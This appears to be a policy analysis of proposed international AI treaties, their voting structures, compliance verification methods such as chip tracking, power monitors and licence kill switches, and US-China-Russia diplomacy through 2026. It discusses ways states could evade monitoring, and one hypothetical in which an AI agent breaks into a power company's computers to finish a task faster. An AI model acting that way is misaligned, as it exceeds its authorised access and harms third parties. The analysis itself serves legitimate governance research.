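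A party could also leave early, after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a system at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data center is 12 months, but Finke chose four because one frontier facility took only about that long. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. If no outsider could build advanced AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

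This reasoning applies better to threats from outsiders than to threats from other members. A departing member that already had data centers full of chips would not need to build any, and could begin training on the day its notice expired. The other members would have four months' warning, whereas MIRI's draft would give them a year and would also take away the departing state's chips, if that state complied.

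Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign, while some less capable states may stay out, but does not say whether Russia signs. If Russia stayed out, a new Russian data center could give all the signatories a reason to leave, which would give Moscow some leverage even without a seat.

### An agency that decides by majority

Other drafts look more like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose Board decides by majority. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same training limits as the MIRI draft but a very different council, with 15 members and no vetoes. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten go to countries elected for two years from different regions.

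Russia would have a guaranteed seat and one of 15 votes. If every member voted, Russia and China would need six others to vote with them to stop an inspection. An accused country could still delay an inspection, because it would have to approve the individual inspectors.

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft also lets a developer train a mid-sized system if the agency does not answer its request within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. An overloaded or deadlocked agency would therefore tend to let training go ahead, whereas under the MIRI draft training cannot proceed if a signature is missing.

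An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but it leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later talks. Until one exists, governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and take suspected breaches to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and the United States could each veto any action there, so Russia would have more power to block enforcement than under either of the later drafts.

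Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that inspectors can count artillery shells without making them less effective, but a cyberweapon depends on secrecy and may be useless once an inspector has seen its code. An agency with 15 governments on its council would make this problem worse, because officials from many more countries might see what the inspectors found.

### A shared project

Governments could put the most advanced AI under one organisation instead of limiting national projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this an International Monopoly and think it would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of limits. Inspectors would not have to judge what each large project was doing, since any large project outside the organisation would break the rules, much as an unlicensed uranium mine would have done under the 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy. However, countries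 might lose sovereignty.

The most concrete version is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by the research group Forethought, which describes it as work in progress. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier systems on their own, and the project would hire one or more companies to build them.

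Votes would follow investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that kept to the rules would receive 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a system or how to enforce the agreement, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders. Either the United States alone or any four founders together could block these decisions.

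Without the requirement for the founders' support, the United States could end up able to make every decision on its own. Companies could buy some of the 23% but wouldn't get votes. If they bought all of it, and the project counted only shares with voting rights, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds. The treaty text that Forethought attaches to its plan omits the founders' requirement.

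China could join as an ordinary member, but even if it bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision on its own. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would refuse to include it. The proposal mentions Russia only as an example of a country that might fall out of good standing and lose access to chips. Control would be shared among the United States and its friends, which would give China and Russia little reason to stop their own programmes.

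The real Intelsat had a better way of sharing power between a leader and its allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, under rules that kept it above half. The most important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If members still disagreed about a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5%, which Canada, Australia and Japan together held, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. An AI body could likewise give each member a power to block that weakens after a fixed time.

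Intelsat worked without the Soviet Union, which set up a rival system called Intersputnik in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small, partly because Soviet satellite communications technology was well behind. China's best AI models trail America's by only months, so a project that excluded China would not control the world's second most advanced AI programme.

China, Russia and the United States already work together on ITER, a project to develop fusion energy whose other members include India and the European Union. According to *lit review of some international organisations*, the European Union has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, but many decisions have to be unanimous. Russia is a full member and can veto those decisions. ITER shows that the three powers can build something together, but it doesn't require any of them to stop its own fusion research. Getting each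 country to stop its own AI research is the hardest part of a shared AI project.

Finke also warns that if an agreement's limits ended only when a particular country joined the shared project, that country could keep them in force by staying out. A successful project might also become stronger than any of its members. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers the possibility that AI progress becomes so fast that the first project to build AGI turns into a world government in practice. Its remedies are temporary rules for running the project and promises to respect the sovereignty of countries outside it, though those promises would be subject to the commitment problem.

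| Design | Who can block a decision | Russia's place |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The United States or China alone | No vote unless both powers invite it onto the Council |
| Finke's proposal | Any party can reject new terms, after which the agreement lapses unless all extend it | Unspecified |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft | Eight of 15 members on most questions | A permanent seat with one vote |
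| Miotti's treaty | Any permanent member of the Security Council, on enforcement | A veto over enforcement |
| Intelsat-style project | The United States alone, or four of nine founders on major questions | Possible ordinary member, or cut off from AI trade |
| ITER-style project | Any member, where the rules require unanimity | A full member |

### The countries without a vote

Under the MIRI draft, almost every country would have to follow rules that it couldn't vote on. The Council may invite other governments to its debates, but only the United States and China decide. Scher and colleagues argue that two governments can react faster than fifteen and that the Council can grow. They also expect other countries to join because members could keep using AI chips under supervision. This might be a good deal for a small state with no chance of building advanced AI itself, because it would get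 access to useful systems and some protection from a race it couldn't influence.

Taiwan's position would be especially awkward because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the agreement's rules without signing it. It already does this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States.

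The reply is less convincing for Russia. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up with today's most advanced AI in perhaps a couple of years. They propose pressing that country to join and, if that fails, sabotaging or destroying its AI projects. Destroying projects in Russia would be extraordinarily dangerous because it has thousands of nuclear warheads. A Council seat might persuade Russia to join, but it would also let Russia veto any inspection anywhere. The United States and China could offer a compromise, such as places for Russian inspectors, full access to inspection findings, and a vote only on questions about Russia's own territory.

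### What the leader gives up

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement. They argue that the lead is worth little if racing towards superintelligence carries even a 10% chance of human extinction. That argument will persuade only a government that believes the estimate.

The United States would keep more than this suggests, because existing models would stay in use and a country with seven times as many chips could run far more copies of them. China might see this as another numerical limit that keeps it in second place. Forethought's plan goes further and gives the United States control of the project, which makes it easier for Washington to accept and much harder for Beijing.

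The leader would also have to trust that nobody would restart suddenly, since the MIRI draft lets countries keep their chips. If the members destroyed their chips and factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier option because it preserves the benefits of today's AI, so countries are more likely to accept it.

### Whether monitoring would help repressive governments

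Enforcing a ban on research requires knowing what researchers are doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while some 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Under their draft, officials would monitor where former AI researchers work, and under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, they would also track the researchers' whereabouts. A government that already watches its critics could use this information for other purposes.

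Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence. They also note that the United States already keeps nuclear research secret and inspects nuclear plants. They propose narrow powers and supervision by several countries. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but it doesn't show that the monitoring would stay narrow. The draft also lets a researcher's own government attend when foreign inspectors interview the researcher. This is meant to prevent misconduct, but few people would report a secret state project in front of one of that state's officials.

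### Better algorithms and fixed limits

Better algorithms would weaken the draft's limits, as they would any cap in FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that needed 10^24 FLOP at the start would need less than 10^22 after a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in about a week without telling the inspectors. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

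The draft's research ban is meant to slow this improvement, and the agency can lower the limits to keep up with any that remains. But the ban is hard to enforce against a few people with ordinary computers, and either Washington or Beijing can reverse a lower limit after 30 days. Under Miotti's treaty, the thresholds are expected to fall and the parties review them at least once a year, but the reductions aren't automatic.

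Existing models create another gap. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that AI systems did not yet seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. But AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. If companies may keep running existing models, inspectors will also have to check whether those models are working on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues expect this to be much harder than checking for new training.

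## Technical research on checking compliance and sharing a power to halt

None of the draft agreements would work unless each government could check on the others. If the United States stopped training large systems, it would need to know where China's AI chips were, what they were running, and whether Chinese researchers were continuing the training elsewhere. China would need the same information about the United States, which has about seven times as much compute to track.

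*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists about a hundred methods for checking compliance and estimates how long most of them would take to set up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main ones into six layers. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, recorders on the cables between them, and sensors for things like power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and spying.

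| Method | Readiness | Estimated time to set up | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Needs no new technology | Under a year | Where data centers are and how big |
| Chips that report their location | Proposed, with the basic parts available | 2–4 years | Roughly where each chip is |
| Inspectors and cameras | Common in other industries | Under 2 years | Equipment and layout, plus code if they may read it |
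| Slow links between groups of chips | Proposed, using existing equipment | 1–2 years | Very little |
| Power sensors | Prototypes on single chips | 1–2 years | Patterns of use, after a brief look at the code |
| Recorders on network cables | Designs | No estimate for full use | Only fingerprints of the data, if they work as planned |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Proposed | 1–5 years, and up to 6 for a shared secure site | Only whether the sample matches, if the site is secure |
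| Security features in chips | Basic versions on sale | 1–5 years | Only agreed facts, if nobody breaks the protection |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | In use in other fields | Under a year | Whatever staff reveal |
| National intelligence | In use | Under a year | Whatever spies can find |

Scher and Thiergart estimated these times and have little confidence in them. They assume that governments want an agreement as badly as the United States wanted action after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A method that was two years away in 2024 is still two years away if nobody has paid for the work.

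Cost estimates are scarcer. For most of the methods that need new technology, Scher and Thiergart think fewer than 200 experts could do the research in a year. Installation would cost far more because, according to Baker and colleagues, precise checks could need a sensor or recorder for each of several million chips.

### Finding the chips

Like the MIRI draft, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to record.

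Chips already in use are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a very large secret project if one government held them all.

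A chip could also report its location by timing signals to servers in known places. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the accuracy at tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. But the chip has to prove its identity with a secret code stored inside it, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips are secure enough to stop a determined government from extracting it.

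Any register of data centers would give a rival a list of targets. Baker and colleagues respond that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases. This is a fair precedent, but missiles on submarines would have survived an attack on those bases, and data centers can't be hidden at sea in the same way.

### Seeing what the chips do

The simplest way to prove that a chip isn't training anything is to show that it has no power. Inspectors could confirm this within months, but the owner would lose everything the chip earns. If chips are allowed to keep doing some work, inspectors have to tell training apart from ordinary use, which is hard because both consist mostly of the same arithmetic. Inspectors could read the code, which requires little new technology but exposes a company's most valuable secrets. Methods that reveal less to inspectors require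 more new technology.

In one fairly discreet method, operators could arrange chips in groups of about 128, with only slow links between groups. This would hinder large training runs, which usually need thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, but a small group could still answer users' questions. Inspectors would check the cables and never see the code. The slow links might interfere with permitted services such as video, and they would restrain training less as researchers learned to train over slow connections.

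Power use also shows what a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson hid training inside permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

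The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if that rate held, a data center with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The test model was also thousands of times smaller than a frontier system, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts the disguise to the monitor. The method depends on an honest initial recording of permitted work. If that recording is dishonest, the monitor can miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong.

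Kimpson describes two other tests from 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp's program identified training with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98%, but it detected only 43% of training under one disguise that it hadn't learned to recognise.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a recorder on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The recorder turns all the traffic into fingerprints, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and can later ask for the data behind some of them to be sent to a secure site. A glass splitter lets the company see exactly what the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.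 The recorder would make it hard to get the results of secret training out of the building, though it wouldn't stop the training itself.

Security features inside the chips could give the most exact account, because a chip can sign a record of what it ran. The UK AI Security Institute has used early versions to test an AI model confidentially with its developer, Anthropic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that these features don't yet work across the many chips a frontier training run would require. Baker and colleagues add that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading chipmakers' protections. Makers usually can't repair such a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

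### Asking people

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need almost no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agency could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

Large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. But a government could choose a small, loyal staff for a secret project, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

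Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission. Their findings are harder to use in public, because a government may not want to reveal its sources and other countries may not believe its claims. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. With only the three layers that rely on people, which could start soonest, it would escape 12.5% of the time. Both figures are probably too low, since a government that can keep its staff from informing can probably also coach them for interviews.

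### One training run from start to finish

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^26 FLOP, and an American company declares a run of 3 × 10^25. It will use 10,000 of the 12,000 H100s in one data center. At 40% of their top speed, the run will take about 87 days. Chinese inspectors could check it like this:

1. Before the run, they count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the register. Cameras then show whether anyone adds or removes a chip.
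2. The company declares its code, data and planned compute. It keeps the files and gives the inspectors only their fingerprints.
3. During the run, the company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, again handing over only fingerprints. Sensors record power use.
4. The inspectors pick short stretches of the run at random. Computers at a secure site repeat them and report only whether the results match. China supplies and runs these computers, while American guards control what leaves the building.
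5. The inspectors add up the work they have confirmed and compare it with everything the 12,000 chips could have done.
6. The secure site tests the finished model for any abilities that the treaty forbids.
7. Meanwhile, Chinese intelligence looks for data centers that the United States hasn't declared, and American employees can contact the inspectors in private.

Random checks in the fourth step can catch even rare misreporting. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a company misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data center. But a false record might still pass the test, and Baker and colleagues say that detecting fakes needs more research.

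The margin of error in the fifth step matters more under a low limit. If inspectors could account for 95% of what the chips might have done, the missing 5% would be about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP over the 87 days. That is less than a fiftieth of this treaty's limit but nearly twice the limit in the MIRI draft. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their findings support a high limit much more than a low one.

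### A key for each government

Governments could also build enforcement into the chips, through licences like the monthly one described at the start. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a licence can instead cover a fixed amount of computation. When the licence runs out, the chip may slow down rather than stop. A new licence can arrive on a portable drive, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

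*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "pause button", which a national regulator or a treaty body would hold. Scher and Thiergart would also let a "counterparty" sign the licences, which in a treaty could mean the rival government. Belfield lists control by several parties as a possible feature of future chips. Together, these ideas would allow a system in which every large data center in the three countries needed monthly signatures from all three governments. Any of the three could then halt the others' AI by withholding its signature.

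The chips stop by default, so an accused government couldn't block its own punishment, as it could in a council where it held a veto. The system would also be fast, because nobody would have to prove a breach or win a vote, but a government with no good reason to stop the chips could do so just as quickly.

**Coercion.** A government could withhold its key to win a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. China and the United States might restrain each other, since either could answer a shutdown with one of its own. But Russia has so little AI that it could halt AI in both countries with almost no harm to itself. If the key applied only to large training runs, hospitals and banks would keep their AI, but the chips would have to distinguish training from ordinary use.

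A cyberattack, a lost key or a political crisis in one capital could stop the chips by mistake. If each of three governments independently failed to sign on time in 1% of months, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown within five years would be 84%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that chance to about 2%. But then no government could halt anything alone, and China and Russia could keep their own chips running while shutting off America's. Longer licences would also reduce accidents but would delay a halt. Even with monthly licences, the company in the example could complete a third of its run after Beijing decided to stop it.

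China would have to trust that American-designed chips contained no hidden way for Washington to turn them off, or to keep its own running without China's signature. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concludes no single test can rule out sabotage by a highly capable opponent during design or manufacture. The two sides could instead design a simple locking device together, attach it to existing chips and take random samples apart to check them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure device of this kind would take two to five years.

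A quicker version would use firmware, the basic software built into a chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, thought that existing chips might support licences within a year, and that physically breaking the lock on thousands of them would be difficult and perhaps expensive. Scher and Thiergart think such a lock is very unlikely to hold against a government. Petrie was writing about buyers of exported chips, whereas a treaty has to restrain a state with its own laboratories and soldiers around the building. A lock would probably delay such a state without guaranteeing a halt, and nobody knows how long the delay would last.

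Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some kind of kill switch. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten would cut the power to the whole building. That works on any chip, whoever made it, but only if the host country lets someone reach the switch.

Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which each government licenses its own chips while its rivals monitor the licensing. This removes the danger of coercion and most of the danger of a foreign accident, but it also removes the shared power to halt. Rivals would have early warning but would need other ways to respond.

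### When smaller data centers are enough

Except for those that rely on people or satellites, these checks apply mainly to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden chips are the part of the problem most likely to become unmanageable as training needs less compute. They rely on a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centers. The program found every one above 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones.

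The next table shows how quickly an undeclared site could exceed a low or high limit if its chips ran at full speed. Real training would take two or three times as long.

| H100s at the site | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Satellites can usually find it | 28 hours | 4 months |
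| 1,000 | Resembles many ordinary buildings | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 4 months | 32 years |

Satellites could therefore help a lot with enforcing a limit of 10^26, because a site small enough to escape notice would need years to exceed it. They would help much less with a limit of 10^24. Intelligence agencies may do better than this single public test, but a government trying to hide a site would make this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 hidden chips can't be ruled out.

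A high limit wouldn't stay useful for long. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in a little over four years. The amount of work chips do per unit of power also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a 10-megawatt building could hold over six times as much compute by then. Developers are also getting better at training across many small sites, none of which would have to look unusual.

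Tracking new chips would slow this decline. If every new chip went to a monitored site, hidden stocks couldn't grow, and inspectors would need to find only the chips that a country had concealed when it joined. Governments would have to start tracking well before they agreed on limits, because each year without a register adds chips that inspectors must find later. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics chips, which are too common to track. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a particular ability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

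### Research without many chips

The limits decay because algorithms improve, and research on algorithms can be very hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas worked at scale.

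Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on such research. Some apply to companies that declare themselves, such as having an AI review their code and report only possible violations. Others are meant to find secret projects through informants, undercover operations or search warrants. An international judge might approve the warrants, but the host country would have to consent to the judge's appointment, which could let its government veto the judge, though not each search.

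The ban itself might reduce frontier research more than the checks would. Scher guesses that making this research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it is least convincing for secret government projects.

Counting researchers will also become less useful as AI does more of the research. A country can copy an AI system far more easily than it can train an expert, and the copies won't talk to inspectors as a human expert might. However, Scher expects monitoring AI systems to raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

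## What the three governments have said, signed and blocked

Better verification would make an agreement easier to keep, but the three governments would still have to want one. Their conduct on AI since 2023 gives some idea of what each would accept. A signed text or a recorded vote is better evidence than a remark to reporters, because other governments can hold a state to it later. Blocking something most countries want is stronger evidence still, because a government loses goodwill by doing it. But most of the texts the three have supported are not binding, so a government could sign or vote for them without intending to limit its own AI.

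### How the three powers voted at the United Nations

No country can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, and the Assembly's resolutions on AI aren't binding. A vote for one shows what a government will support in public, which may be more than it would accept in a treaty.

| Date | Subject | For, against, abstaining | What the three powers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, in committee | Autonomous weapons | 164, 5, 8 | Russia voted against and China abstained |
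| March 2024 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | No vote | The United States led it and the others let it pass |
| November 2024, in committee | Military uses of AI | 165, 2, 6 | Russia voted against |
| Late 2025 | AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 118, 9, 44 | The United States and Russia voted against |
| February 2026 | Members of a scientific panel on AI | 117 for, 2 against | The United States voted against |
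| November 2026, in committee | AI and development | 79, 57, 42 | Russia wrote it and China voted for it |

At first the General Assembly's members agreed on a good deal, at least about civilian AI. More than 120 countries backed the American draft of March 2024, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). A Chinese draft on helping poorer countries develop AI passed without a vote that July. In August 2025 the members agreed, again without a vote, to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

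The United States then turned against this work. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally. When the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members the following February, only the United States and one other country voted no (AP 2026). The panel publishes assessments and has no power over any government, so Washington would presumably object much more to a UN agency with inspectors.

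American policy changed largely because a new president took office. China and Russia know that any agreement on advanced AI would have to survive several such changes.

Russia has been more consistent, voting against all three texts on military uses. Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted with it in 2023, according to the United Nations record. Only North Korea did in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

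China did not vote against any of the six resolutions. This is weak evidence that it would accept limits, because supporting a non-binding resolution is an easy way to look cooperative. It abstained on autonomous weapons, which its army is developing.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly on AI, but rarely. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the United States sent mainly technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. This remains the clearest written understanding about AI between the two countries, though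 it covers only one decision and nobody can verify compliance.

The United States and China then held no official AI dialogue until 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds the gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side at the mid-September talks, the first official talks solely about AI since Trump returned to office, according to Chen (2026) in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

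After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the White House described the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and would open a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives nearly the same terms.

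According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses the old term. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would make the change because "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal. In official American usage, the new term now covers all AI, including programs that sort email. Researchers use the same word for systems much smarter than people, so a treaty banning "superintelligence" would need to define it carefully.

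That disagreement is harmless in itself, but the two governments also haven't explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it's unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's computers while looking for a faster way to finish a task. Washington might treat this as a private company's mistake that it has no duty to report, while Beijing might treat it as an attack. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan, but a government could avoid reporting an incident by deciding that it didn't meet that standard.

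Like the Berlin Air Safety Centre, a channel of this kind has a narrow task and needs no votes. The two armies also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These steps are useful, and rivals have sustained this kind of cooperation before.

The US-China talks may not lead any further. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the support of two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and act on what they find. Kratsios wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said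 that AI must develop under human control. Trump's view matters more here than the wording of the fact sheet because, as the models of an AI race suggest, a government that fears only its rival has little reason to accept limits while it is ahead.

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should treat each other as sovereign equals and that neither should seek a one-sided absolute advantage, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang was describing the whole relationship, but the same principle would rule out a shared AI project in which the United States held most of the votes. A two-member council in which each government had a veto would be easier to reconcile with it.

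### A promise that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. No written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement.

Without a text, it is hard to tell what Trump and Xi agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions from the same interview, including that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would bar a drone from picking its own target, while the second would probably allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation.

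The promise may still mean something, since the leaders discussed the subject and a senior official was willing to describe the result on television. But China or the next American president could deny the broad version without contradicting anything either country has signed. The November 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons covers far less, but it is better evidence because both governments published it.

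### Chips and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The new measures cover data centers in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a license, but Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply.

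China and the United States also disagree about distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In an April memo, the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). American companies suspected that thousands of fake accounts were collecting their models' answers. From Washington's point of view, a limit on new American models would be less useful if Chinese companies could keep copying the old ones.

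Restrictions on the models themselves may follow. In July the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese officials were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's best models, according to Quartz (2026). At a conference in Shanghai shortly before, Xi had presented China as the leading champion of open-source AI.

Export controls reduce American companies' sales and Chinese companies' access to computing power, so they are better evidence of each government's priorities than an agreement to exchange views. They suggest that Washington would rather restrain China by withholding technology, which doesn't require Beijing's consent, than negotiate common limits that would also apply to American companies. Bessent expressed the same preference when he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

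These disputes have not stopped the talks. Trump and Xi agreed to the AI dialogue a month after the distillation memo. During the Cold War, too, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union while Washington negotiated arms treaties with it. Export controls could even help a negotiation, since the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. Brookings lists both the chip controls and China's access to American models among the issues the two sides will have to address in the dialogue.

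That offer would lose value as China learned to do without American chips. Each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to Huawei, and a system of licensed chips would be harder to set up if the two countries no longer used the same hardware. If Washington wants to trade its controls for something, it has a reason to do so fairly soon.

### What China, Russia and the United States signed together

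The three powers came closest to a joint text on AI in November 2026. The Moscow Times, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that negotiators were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals (*Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use*, 2026). They had turned to this subject partly because the larger disputes, over Ukraine and North Korea, were largely off the agenda.

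AI in nuclear command looks like one of the easiest subjects to agree on. No leader wants a computer to decide to start a nuclear war, and a promise to keep humans in charge wouldn't reduce any company's sales. China and the United States have already made such a promise to each other.

Xi, Putin and Trump met on 19 November and issued a declaration with four points. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text:

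1. They will work to reform the UN so that it responds better to global challenges.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined fuel.
3. They consider "the principle of state consent" and the immunity of state officials to be of paramount importance, and say that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction.
4. They repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

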